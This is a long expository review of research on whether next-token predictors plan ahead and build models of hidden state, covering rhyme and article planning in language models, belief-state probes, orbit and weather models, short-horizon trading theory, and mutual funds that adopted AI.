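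Ma and Rui's line-break test detects planning only if a model stores information about the rhyme at the line break and uses it later. A model could also plan by looking back at the word "fright" each time it chose a word and writing towards a rhyme throughout the line, but it would fail the test. A model's size doesn't determine where it stores the rhyme. Maar and colleagues could steer the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 at the line break, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama model stored nothing there that it later used. Ma and Rui don't explain what makes Gemma different.

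The model family also matters. When Ma and Rui changed the state at the rhyme word, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model switched rhymes 42% of the time, a Gemma 3 model of the same size 78%, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 87%. Hanna and Ameisen tested only Qwen-3, so their thresholds of 8 and 14 billion parameters may be too high for other families.

These results suggest that once models reach about 1 billion parameters, an upcoming word influences the word before it. In Qwen-3, this influence becomes strong enough to produce reliably correct grammar at 8 to 14 billion parameters. Planning of whole lines is less consistent, and parameter count alone poorly predicts which models do it.

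### Why planning might come late

To choose "an", a model must guess the noun that follows, learn that this noun begins with a vowel sound, and connect that fact to the choice of article. Planning for a rhyme requires different connections, and Hanna and Ameisen found that the models used separate mechanisms for the two. Each kind of planning therefore takes up its own capacity. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have used up simpler ways to reduce the loss, and that they first learn the kinds of planning that reduce it most. If so, a small model that fails to plan is probably using its parameters in ways that reduce the loss more than planning would.

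Next-token training also limits the penalty for failing to plan. Suppose a model gives "a" a high probability where the training text has "an". The mistake raises the loss on that token, but the model makes its next prediction from the real text, which includes "an", so "accountant" is now easy to predict. A model that writes its own text has to continue from "a" with a noun that fits. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own output may therefore be under more pressure to plan.

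Evidence is mixed on whether assistant training makes models plan ahead more. Maar and colleagues found that models with assistant training scored higher on their planning measures than models with only pre-training. In Qwen-3, assistant training helped with "is" and slightly hurt with "an". Assistant training often includes imitating good answers as well as reinforcement learning, so neither comparison isolates the effect of a model having to continue from its own mistakes.

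### Larger models and longer distances

All the open models in these studies are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so a 14-billion-parameter model that has just learned to choose "an" when "accountant" is the next word is a poor guide to how far ahead the leading models can look.

Some newer evidence comes from a large model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that turns a model's internal state into ordinary English. One copy of the model describes the state, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet, the descriptions showed it planning to end on "rabbit" before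 it reached that word.

This suggests that the behaviour seen in Claude 3.5 Haiku persists in a much more capable model. The evidence is only one couplet, though, and the descriptions can be wrong. In one of Anthropic's examples, the method produced a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the descriptions also depend on which layer of the network researchers examine. Even an accurate description of a planned word would not show how much that word shaped the rest of the line. Opus 4.6 has also been trained as an assistant, so its planning may come partly from reinforcement learning on whole answers.

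These studies all test looking ahead over short distances. "An" comes one word before "accountant", Wu and colleagues measured the myopia gap on 64-token passages, and the rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break on average. Ma and Rui also trained simple classifiers to read future words from models' internal states in ordinary text. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens it was about the same as guessing from word frequencies. With only 1,000 training passages, the classifiers may have missed something, but rhyme seems to be a special case because it fixes part of a later word in advance.

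Few words in a novel are fixed in this way. A model halfway through a murder mystery would gain little from choosing the exact words of the last chapter, and more from representing who had the key and when the train left. A test for a single planned word would miss this knowledge, even if the model had worked out the whole plot.

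## Does accurate short-term prediction produce a deep model of the process?

There is a mathematical argument that a good enough next-symbol predictor must learn the process behind the text. The argument is sound for a predictor that carries a running summary of what it has read, but it may not apply to a transformer, which can look back at the text.

### How predicting one step can mean predicting them all

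Suppose a source writes a sequence of letters by repeatedly tossing a fair coin to choose between an A and a pair of Bs. It might produce ABBAABBBBA. Shalizi and Shalizi use this source as a test case in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*. To predict the next letter as well as possible, a reader needs to know only whether a pair is unfinished. If it is, the next letter is B; otherwise, A and B are equally likely.

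The reader can keep track of whether a pair is open without rereading anything. When no pair is open, a B opens one and an A changes nothing. When a pair is open, the next B closes it.

A running summary of this kind is a state. Let Sₜ be the state after *t* letters and xₜ₊₁ the next letter. The state has to meet two conditions:

- Sₜ gives the right probabilities for xₜ₊₁.
- Sₜ and xₜ₊₁ together determine the next state, Sₜ₊₁.

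The old state gives the probability of each possible next letter, and each of those letters leads to a new state, which gives the probabilities for the letter after that. For two letters,

P(xₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂ | all earlier letters) = P(xₜ₊₁ | Sₜ) × P(xₜ₊₂ | Sₜ₊₁),

and the same step extends the prediction as far as anyone likes. With a pair open, for example, the chance that the next three letters are BAB is 1 × ½ × ½ = ¼. A state built to predict one letter therefore predicts the whole future as well as the full history does.

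The most compact state that does this is the causal state. Two histories share a causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. The source of paired Bs has just two causal states, although it can produce endlessly many histories. *Computational Mechanics* (1999) showed that causal states are the minimal representation consistent with accurate prediction. (The name promises too much, since Shalizi and Shalizi note that the states may not be causes in any strong sense.)

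Two histories can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after it. Suppose a source repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, and a reader joins partway through. After seeing either "01" or "10", the reader should give even odds on the next digit. But "01" can only be the fixed part of the pattern, so a random digit follows and then certainly a 0. After "10", the chance of a 0 two digits later is only ¼. A reader who treated the two histories as the same would therefore do worse one step later. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) proves the general point that a state good enough for a fixed number of steps may lack information needed when the next symbol arrives.

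This is a reason for a next-token predictor to track slow variables that don't affect the next token but may affect a later one.

### A transformer can look again

A recurrent network has to carry such a state because it keeps no other record of the earlier text. A transformer can still access the earlier digits, so it can treat "01" and "10" identically when it predicts the next digit, then tell them apart by attending to both digits once the next one has arrived.

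*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can predict every next token perfectly even if the vector it predicts from doesn't contain enough information to predict the rest of the sequence. The theorem doesn't show whether training produces such a model.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added the missing condition to training. Their model has to predict the next token, and also predict its own next internal state from only its present state and that token. If it does both perfectly, the induction argument applies to it. They trained it on 91 million random routes through Manhattan, each written as a series of turns, and compared it with an ordinary next-token model.

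| | Ordinary training | With state prediction | True street map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top prediction is a legal turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The route between a new pair of places is valid | 97.0% | 98.7% | 100% |
| The route is still valid after random detours | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Two routes to the same corner get the same continuation | 65% | 71% | 100% |

The ordinary model never chose an illegal turn in the first test, but it often treated the same street corner as two different places, depending on the route taken to get there. It had learned much of the map, and the detours showed some of what it hadn't learned.

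On ordinary text, the extra objective mattered much less. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Adding state prediction slightly worsened next-token perplexity, from 10.5 to 10.8 or 10.9, and raised the average score on standard benchmarks from 58.8% to at most 59.2%. At this size, then, next-token loss did not favor a more compact state than the model already had.

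### Do trained transformers track hidden states anyway?

A predictor often can't know the hidden state for certain, so the best it can do is assign a probability to each possibility, such as 60% for the gardener, 30% for the colonel and 10% for the constable, and revise these with each clue. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial sources with three to five hidden states. They calculated the correct belief state for every sequence, then looked for a linear formula to recover it from the model's internal state. For one source, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The formula recovered this fractal from the transformer's internal state, and the recovered fractal became sharper as training progressed.

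Their other source writes two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next prediction. The distances between the model's internal states closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs (an R-squared of 0.95) and only loosely matched those between the next-token predictions (0.31). So the model kept distinctions that didn't yet affect its predictions. These distinctions were spread across its layers but largely absent from the last one, which fits Hu, Ahn and colleagues' theorem about the final vector. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, later found that the attention heads in such models update beliefs using an approximate version of Bayes' rule that can run on all the tokens in parallel.

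A formula can recover beliefs that a transformer never learned to compute, though. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sources with four hidden states until their predictions were nearly optimal. When the symbols gave clear evidence of the hidden state, a linear formula recovered the correct beliefs with an R-squared of 0.93. But it did about as well on an untrained transformer with random parameters, and a formula that used only the last four tokens did as well or better. A random network mixes recent tokens in so many ways that a formula can often reconstruct the belief from the mixture. To test whether a transformer uses a belief, researchers have to change the belief and see whether the predictions change too, as with planned words.

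Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, did this with six open language models. The models had to learn each of 40 artificial sources from a sequence of 20,000 letters in their context. Thirty of the sources were new, so the models had presumably never seen most of them. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear formula recovered the correct beliefs with an R-squared of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief over the last ten letters with a different one, the models predicted what the new belief implied, in some cases about as accurately as usual. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

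These models were still far from perfect. Across most sources, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 predicted only about as well as a rule that looks at the last three to five letters. Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model, did no better than a rule that looks at only one letter on 10 of the 20 sources in two of the four families. Balcells and colleagues also chose sources with little randomness. They could not establish whether the part of a belief that doesn't matter for the next letter affects later letters.

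Real text differs from all these sources because its hidden variables are mixed up with grammar, topic and other features. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) adds a slow variable to ordinary prose. Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents and nudged it at every token in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one switched to a neighbour after about 20 tokens on average. Each token provided only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about which direction was active.

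A new model with 110 million parameters then learned to predict these documents. A linear formula applied to its internal state identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how Jerpelea had made the text. Another model was trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving round the ring, so it learned to recognise the eight directions but not how they follow one another. It scored 52% on the same documents. The two models scored the same before the first switch in each document, where knowing the ring can't help. So next-token training had taught the first model both the slow variable's present value and something about how it changes.

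That is good evidence of tracking in a small model with a faint signal. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) left open whether language models hold belief states about natural variables, such as the kind of discourse they are reading. The number of possible combinations of hidden variables need not prevent a model from tracking them. Ten variables with three values each have 59,049 joint states, but if they vary independently, a model can track them with 20 numbers, two for each variable. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers do something like this.

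### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions without knowing why they move that way. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a next-token predictor would resemble Kepler or Newton.

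They simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each as a sequence of positions, either a week or six months apart. To turn positions into tokens, they divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position, and its predictions on new solar systems had an R-squared above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

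Vafa and colleagues then briefly trained the model further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. If it had already represented masses, distances and velocities, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, they used a program to search for the formula that best fit the model's predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, one of them sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same program recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple method that used the true masses and positions.

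A heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path, so positions reveal little about a planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem in the formula test by including two known forces from each test system, so that only distance could account for the changes in force. The model still failed, so it hadn't organised its knowledge in a way that made force easy to learn, though it may have organised it in some other useful way.

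Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found three reasons for this in *From Kepler to Newton*. The first was that positions were divided into bins. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated to the model as distant ones, so it has to learn which positions are close together. Vafa's model had only partly learned this, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on distance. In a simpler test with waves, a model with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

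Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers avoids this problem, but small errors then build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the model to handle imperfect input. With a moderate amount of noise, plain numbers worked better than bins at every amount of data they tried.

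The model now predicted well, but it still represented ellipses better than forces. What changed this was the length of the context. Over a short time step *h*, Newton's laws give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × *h*².

A model that can see only the last two positions has everything it needs to predict the next one except the acceleration, which it must compute as force divided by mass. A model that can see 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

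| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared for recovering the force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| R-squared for recovering the shape of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Prediction error over many steps | higher | lower |

The model that represented the force more exactly predicted less accurately. Fitting an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit averages out noise, while errors in a calculation from two points carry forward. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours the ellipse here, and a model learned the force law only because Liu and colleagues prevented it from fitting an ellipse.

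Liu and colleagues also made the problem easier. Every planet in their data orbits the same sun, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass, which can't be worked out from two positions. Liu and colleagues thus recovered a clean force law in a setting where the main slow variable, the star's mass, was the same in every example. They suggest that a model based on forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations, such as a second star passing close by, but they didn't test this.

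The ellipse still counts as slow knowledge. The force on a planet changes at every step, but the size and shape of its orbit stay the same, and the long-context model represented these slow variables almost perfectly, though it had not learned the mechanism behind them.

### Copying, and the weather

An even simpler shortcut works surprisingly well on physical systems. *Context parroting* (2025) describes a forecaster that has no model of anything and copies from earlier in its input. If a pendulum swung a certain way the last time it was in this position, the forecaster predicts that it will do so again. This method beat leading general-purpose forecasting models on data from dynamical systems. It resembles the copying that induction heads do when they help a language model repeat a surname. Because copying can score well at both short and long range, a good forecast of a system that repeats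 itself is weak evidence that the forecaster has learned any physics. Copying has more trouble when the baseline drifts, because future values may then be absent from the input.

Slow changes in the ocean affect the atmosphere for months, but several AI weather models learn from steps of only six hours. In *Skilful global seasonal predictions from a machine learning weather model trained on reanalysis data*, Kent, Scaife and colleagues (2025) ran one of these models, ACE2, through 23 past winters. They kept the sea's departures from normal temperatures fixed at their values from the start of November. ACE2's forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that strongly affects European winters, had a correlation of 0.47 with what happened, and its skill was similar to that of a leading physics-based model. The model had evidently learned from six-hour steps how the atmosphere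 responds to a warm or cold ocean over a season. But it didn't have to predict the ocean, because the researchers supplied the sea temperatures. Its forecast for the extreme winter of 2009–10 also suggested that it may struggle with seasons outside the range of its training data.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested that limit directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They retrained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data with all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed. It predicted global weather about as well as before but could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some success with Category 5 storms there. This suggests that it could generalize from strong storms in one basin to those in another, but not from weak storms to strong ones.

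### What makes a shortcut fail?

For the source of paired Bs, a shortcut can predict almost as well as the correct method. A predictor that sees only the last 10 letters can't tell whether a pair is open when all 10 are Bs. This happens once in 32 letters and raises the average loss by about 0.008 bits. With a window of 20 letters, it happens once in 1,024 and raises the loss by about 0.00025 bits. A longer window never makes the shortcut correct, but it removes nearly all of the incentive to replace it, even though the correct method needs only one bit of memory.

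A large penalty may not be enough either, if the model can't find the better method through small improvements. In a puzzle that Hu, Ahn and colleagues studied, several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write down the one that reaches a given goal. After the first step there is only one way to continue, so models quickly learn to follow the path. But they guess the first step, so with five paths they succeed one time in five. Hu, Ahn and colleagues proved that once a model has learned to follow paths perfectly, learning to choose the first step is at least as hard as a problem on which gradual training is notoriously bad. Their own design, which also has to predict backwards from the end of the path, solved the puzzle.

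Variety in the data matters because training doesn't favour a deep model over a shortcut that works on every training example. Vafa and colleagues found an example in the board game Othello. When they asked models trained on lists of moves to reconstruct the whole board, the models often got it wrong in ways that left the set of legal next moves unchanged. Training had required only legal moves, so it hadn't penalised the models for confusing boards that allow the same moves. The missing cyclones had a similar effect, since the remaining data didn't penalise a model for making every storm weak.

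Noise can help or hurt. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a moderate amount of noise in the input made the model more robust, but noise also makes fitting an ellipse to a long history work better than calculating forces from two points. When Abdullah X made the symbols weak evidence of the hidden state, training no longer improved how well the transitions between hidden states could be recovered. The models still predicted almost optimally, because with such weak evidence there was little to gain from knowing the state.

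Capacity has the least straightforward effect. A model needs enough of it to represent the process, and the smallest model that Balcells and colleagues tested often fell short. But spare memory also lets a model keep its history instead of summarising it. Vafa and colleagues trained several designs on a toy world in which an agent moves along a line of five positions, then measured how consistently each design treated different routes to the same position as equivalent, with 1 as a perfect score. Although the transformer and an older recurrent design both predicted legal moves without error, the transformer scored 0.48 and the recurrent design, which has to compress its history into a fixed-size state, scored 0.78.

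## Why would a trader who sells tomorrow study fundamentals?

Tomorrow's share price depends on what other traders will know by then and what they will pay, whereas a planet's next position and the next word of a finished novel don't depend on what forecasters expect. A trader who must sell tomorrow therefore gains from studying a company only if something causes the price to reflect her knowledge before she sells.

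In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A competitor who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick. The others are doing the same, so she has to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Keynes also argued that it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you expect the market to value it at 20 in three months, because you would lose 5 by selling then, even if you were right about its value.

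Suppose a share trades at $50 and a trader works out that it is worth $60. She buys today and sells tomorrow. If the company publishes the facts overnight, the price goes to $60 and she makes $10. If it publishes nothing and nobody else finds out, she should expect to sell at $50 and make nothing. If other traders make the same discovery and their buying closes 30% of the gap, she makes $3. Let α be the chance of publication before she sells, and *q* the fraction of the gap that other traders close if there is no publication. Her expected gain is

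[α + (1 − α)*q*] × gap.

She expects $3.14 with α at 2% and *q* at 30%, but 20 cents if *q* is zero. The earlier example of a 10% mispricing assumed that gaps close at a steady rate, but they close only through publication and other traders' orders.

In *Herd on the Street*, Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) describe and then dispute the traditional argument that a trader's short horizon shouldn't matter. A trader who plans to sell in five minutes cares about the price in five minutes. That price depends on the price people will then expect five minutes later, and so on until the asset pays out. Each trader should therefore behave as if she were holding to the end. But this works only if later buyers will know what she knows, because they won't pay extra for a fact they haven't heard.

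### Learning what others are learning

In the model of Froot and colleagues, a share eventually pays *a* + *b*. We can think of *a* as the value of a company's existing products and *b* as the value of its research. Each speculator has time to study only one of them. The speculators trade with market makers, dealers who see the total of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the share's value. Other people trade at random for reasons of their own, so the market makers can't tell which orders come from someone who knows something. Events happen in this order:

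1. Each speculator chooses whether to study products or research.
2. They all submit orders. The market carries out half of them on day 1 and half on day 2, and nobody knows in advance which half hers will be in.
3. They all sell on day 3.
4. The share's true value becomes public, with probability α just before they sell and otherwise afterwards.

Suppose α is zero, so the truth always comes out after the speculator has sold. If her order goes through on day 1, she can still profit, because the day 2 orders use the same information and push the price further in the same direction. If she is the only one who studied research, no later order reflects what she learned and she should expect to make nothing, so she does better by studying whatever the others are studying.

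If α is 1, the incentive reverses. Every speculator sells at the true value, and others who know the same fact only raise the price she pays. Speculators therefore spread out, and if products and research matter equally, half study products and half study research. Froot and colleagues prove that no other split would make prices more accurate.

With α at zero, the only stable outcomes are that everyone studies products or everyone studies research. An even split collapses once one person switches, because the group she left can no longer trade profitably and its members want to follow her. Froot and colleagues solved some cases with intermediate values of α numerically, using 20 speculators and two equally important facts. The speculators split evenly at α = 0.25 but crowded towards one fact at α = 0.05.

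A company that reports quarterly publishes its accounts on about 1.6% of trading days. Companies release other news too, and those values of α come from an invented market, so the comparison is rough. Still, a trader with a one-day horizon may well be in the range where it pays to copy other people's research.

Froot and colleagues then replaced one of the facts with something unrelated to the share's value, such as a pattern in a price chart. If everyone studied the chart, orders would carry no information, so market makers would ignore them, the price wouldn't move, and nobody would profit. But if α is small and a minority of speculators study the company, market makers have to respond to orders, and they can't tell which ones come from the chart readers. A chart reader who buys on day 1 then profits when other chart readers buy on day 2.

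In the numerical example, there were two stable outcomes at α = 0.005, one in which most speculators studied the chart and one in which everyone studied the company. At α = 0.015, studying the company was always more profitable, so nobody chose the chart. The model therefore shows that most traders could rationally study something irrelevant, but it doesn't show that they are likely to. Nobody could detect the problem from past prices, because price changes would still be unpredictable from public information.

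These results depend on who buys when the speculators sell. If the buyers were new speculators who would hold the share until it paid out, they would want to know about both products and research, and the price would reflect both. Froot and colleagues concede that this would remove the herding, but they sketch a version in which it returns. In that version, a company always has many research projects under way, one of them reports its results each period, and each generation of speculators crowds onto a single project. With 20 projects, a speculator who studies one that no one else is studying has only about a 10% chance that it reports or that the next generation chooses it.

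A patient investor could avoid all this by holding on until the truth came out. Keynes thought such investors existed but faced serious disadvantages. They need more money in reserve to survive price swings, they can't safely borrow as much, and the committees that employ them tend to regard unconventional choices as rash.

### News that is still far away

Even if other traders learn the same fact, they may not act on it in time. Dow and Gorton (1994), in *Arbitrage Chains*, consider traders with limited horizons who receive private information about a distant event. A trader with good news buys only if a later informed trader is likely to push the price up before she has to sell. That later trader also buys only if another is likely to follow him, so the first trader's decision depends on a chain of future traders that reaches as far as the event.

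Suppose a drug trial will report on day 10, and a few traders find out early that it succeeded. Each can hold shares for only one day, and buying and selling a share costs $0.50. Each day there is a 20% chance that another informed trader turns up, and his buying would raise the price by $2. A trader who gets the news on day 9 buys, because the result comes out the next day. A trader who gets it on day 8 can expect to gain only 20% of $2, or $0.40, which doesn't cover her costs. A trader who gets it on day 7 knows that no informed trader would buy on day 8, so she has no reason to buy either. The same is true on every earlier day, so nobody trades on the news until day 9.

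If the chance of another informed trader were 50%, buying on day 8 would bring in $1 on average, and the chain could stretch back to day 1. Dow and Gorton also require that a trader's own order not immediately move the price all the way to its new level, because then she would make no profit.

A more capable analyst might learn the trial's result on day 1 instead of day 8, but she wouldn't trade on it any sooner if the chance that someone else acts on the news next stayed at 20%. More capable rivals would make a difference because they would raise that chance.

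### Studying the company or studying the other traders

*Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019) models what happens when every investor's processing power grows. Each investor lives for one period, in which she buys shares, collects one dividend and sells the shares to the next generation. Before she trades, she divides her processing power between fundamentals, which here means the next dividend, and demand data, which cover orders from people who trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value.

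Fundamentals matter to the trader because dividends change slowly. In the version fitted to American companies, a dividend $1 higher than expected raises the next one by $0.98 on average, the one after by $0.96, and so on. She will never collect those later dividends, but at an interest rate of 5% they add $14 to the price the next generation will pay her. A $1 surprise is therefore worth $15 to her, even if she holds the share for only one period.

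Demand data contain no information about future dividends, but they help her interpret the price. Suppose the price is $3 higher than past dividends justify. Buying by informed investors raises it by $2 for every $1 by which the next dividend will beat expectations, and uninformed buying raises it by $1 per block of shares. If her demand data show that uninformed people bought one block, they account for $1 of the $3. She can infer from the remaining $2 that the dividend will be $1 higher than expected, without studying the company.

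This method works better when prices contain more news. Let *s* be the price's response to dividend news divided by its response to uninformed orders, which is 2 in the example. Let *F* be the precision of her information about fundamentals and *X* the precision of her information about demand, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. She chooses *F* and *X* to maximize

*F* + *s*²*X*, subject to *F*² + χ*X*² ≤ *K*.

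Here *K* is her processing power and χ is the relative cost of demand data. The best choice satisfies

*X*/*F* = *s*²/χ.

Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate χ at about 21. If *s* is 1, she should have about 5% as much precision about demand as about fundamentals. The two precisions are equal when *s* is about 4.6, and her precision about demand is almost five times as high as her precision about fundamentals when *s* is 10.

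### Fundamentals first, then demand, then both

When processing power is scarce, investors use nearly all of it on fundamentals. Few know anything about the next dividend, so the price contains little news and *s* is close to zero, which makes demand data almost useless. Veldkamp and Farboodi explain in an article for general readers that looking for "dumb money" is pointless when everyone is uninformed.

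As processing power grows, more traders are informed and *s* rises, which makes demand data more valuable. Demand data also have increasing returns for a while, because investors who have them learn more from the price and trade on what they learn. Their trades put more dividend news into the price, which makes demand data more useful to everyone else. Data on fundamentals have decreasing returns, because investors who know the same thing have already bid up the price.

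Farboodi and Veldkamp give exact formulas for a simpler version in which the asset pays one dividend and then expires. The table shows the results of those formulas at four levels of processing power, where 100% is the highest level at which this version has a solution.

| Processing power | Share of it spent on fundamentals | Precision about fundamentals (peak = 100) | Precision about demand (peak = 100) |
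|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 39 | 2 |
| 50% | 93% | 85 | 26 |
| 87% | 75% | 100 | 66 |
| 100% | 50% | 88 | 100 |

As processing power grows, the fraction investors devote to fundamentals falls from the start, but they keep learning more about fundamentals until processing power reaches 87%. The version with long-lived shares, fitted to real data, also has a period in which investors study fundamentals less even though their total processing power is growing.

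The simpler version breaks down beyond 100% because investors would know so much that the asset would become nearly riskless, and they would want to buy enormous amounts of it. Long-lived shares never become that safe because an investor's payoff includes the price at which she sells. The next generation will have even more data than she does, so that price will react strongly to news that doesn't exist yet. Farboodi and Veldkamp call this "future information risk."

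No amount of data today can remove this risk, so investors remain cautious and *s* levels off. *X*/*F* then levels off too, and investors expand both kinds of study in fixed proportion. Demand data can't take over completely in any case, because if nobody studied companies, the price would contain no dividend news for investors to uncover with demand data.

### Is there a capability threshold?

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, investors study fundamentals from the start, not only after reaching some threshold of capability. They then shift towards demand data, and eventually increase both. Their forecasts of dividends improve even while they study companies less. By the end of the simulation, nearly all the accuracy of those forecasts comes from demand data, which let investors extract what others have discovered. Someone who measured only how much traders researched companies would wrongly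 conclude that they were using less long-horizon knowledge.

The mix also depends on the capability of the whole market. One investor is too small to affect *s*, so if only her processing power doubles, *F* and *X* both rise by 41% and their ratio stays the same. She shifts towards demand data only when other investors become more capable.

This result depends partly on the main version's assumption that processing improves equally for both kinds of data. Farboodi and Veldkamp also tried making demand data steadily easier to process relative to fundamentals. Investors still started with fundamentals, because demand data are worthless at first however easy they are to process, but they later cut back on fundamentals more sharply. The ratio *X*/*F* still settled down in the long run. If software that reads company reports instead made fundamentals easier to process, so quickly that χ rose as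 fast as *s*², *X*/*F* would never change and the shift would not happen.

Because the processing constraint squares precision, the first bit of precision about anything uses almost no capacity, so investors always study at least a little of both fundamentals and demand. If each unit of precision instead used as much capacity as the last, investors would study only fundamentals until *s*² reached χ, the threshold for demand data. (Farboodi and Veldkamp's appendix puts this threshold at *s* = 1, which seems to leave out the extra capacity that demand data requires.) Neither version includes a fixed cost of getting started, such as the $1 million research team in the earlier example. With a large enough fixed cost, fundamentals would have a threshold too.

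The model also assumes that the dividend always becomes public before the investor sells. That is reasonable when each period is a year, but a trader who holds for a day will usually sell before the next accounts come out. She is more like the traders in Froot and colleagues' model, or in Dow and Gorton's, who may ignore a fact if nobody else will act on it before they sell.

For short horizons, I worry most about the assumption that uninformed orders in one period don't help investors predict orders in the next. This may be roughly true from year to year, but it often isn't from day to day, because a pension fund may spread a large purchase over a week. A trader who detects the purchase on Monday can expect more buying on Tuesday, so demand data help her predict the price at which she will sell even if nobody in the market knows anything about the company. Farboodi and Veldkamp acknowledge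 that persistent demand would play the same role in their model as dividend news. A day trader with little processing power might therefore start with demand data and turn to fundamentals only later.

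## What have trading systems done as they became more capable?

Farboodi and Veldkamp's theory of how investors divide their growing processing power treats fundamentals as a single quantity, the next dividend. Real investors also choose how far ahead to look, such as whether to study the earnings a company will report next quarter or in three years. American mutual funds that adopted AI seem to have shifted towards studying nearer-term earnings.

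### Funds that hired AI specialists

In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment* (2026), Huang and You followed 3,642 actively managed US funds from 2010 to 2023. They couldn't see what software a fund used, so they looked at its managers. They used a language model to search each manager's biography for AI training, work experience or credentials, or for use of machine learning in investing, and checked the results by hand. A fund counted as an AI fund from the quarter in which it first hired a manager with at least one of these. By 2023 there were 172 AI funds, about 8% of the sample, managing roughly $2.2 trillion.

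Funds traded more after hiring AI specialists. Their average turnover, the share of its portfolio that a fund replaces in a year, rose from 0.598 to 0.811, which implies that the typical holding period fell from about 20 months to 15. Turnover at similar funds without AI specialists hardly changed, from 0.600 to 0.607. But when Huang and You compared each fund with its own past and allowed for changes common to all funds, the AI funds' additional increase fell from about 0.21 to 0.05. Much of the raw increase therefore probably reflects differences between funds or between years.

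Huang and You compared each quarter's trades with the companies' later earnings to find out how far ahead the funds were looking. If a fund tends to buy before earnings rise, its trades contain information about those earnings. The table shows the change in a company's annual earnings, as a percentage of its assets, associated with each 1% of a portfolio spent on its shares.

| Earnings reported | Other funds | AI funds |
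|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 quarters later | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| 5 to 8 quarters later | 0.05 | −0.06 |
| 9 to 12 quarters later | 0.04 | −0.09 |

The first row is strong evidence because the difference between the two groups has a t-statistic of 10.7. The t-statistics in the other two rows are only about −2, which is weak evidence for a sample of more than six million observations.

Huang and You also paired each AI fund with a fund of similar size, age, turnover and number of holdings. Relative to its partner, an AI fund's trades became more closely tied to earnings in the first year after adoption (by 0.50 in the units of the table) and less closely tied to those in the third (by 0.53). The results were similar for shares a fund held continuously before and after the hire, so the funds hadn't simply moved into companies whose next few quarters are easy to forecast.

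A fund that already wanted to trade faster might also be more likely to hire an AI specialist. Huang and You therefore used two influences on hiring that should not otherwise affect a fund's horizon: the managers' ties, before 2010, to universities strong in AI research, and the distance from the fund's office to the nearest AI hub. Funds that were more likely to adopt AI for these reasons showed the same pattern. In data from 2000 to 2009, when few funds had AI specialists, neither influence predicted how trades related to later earnings.

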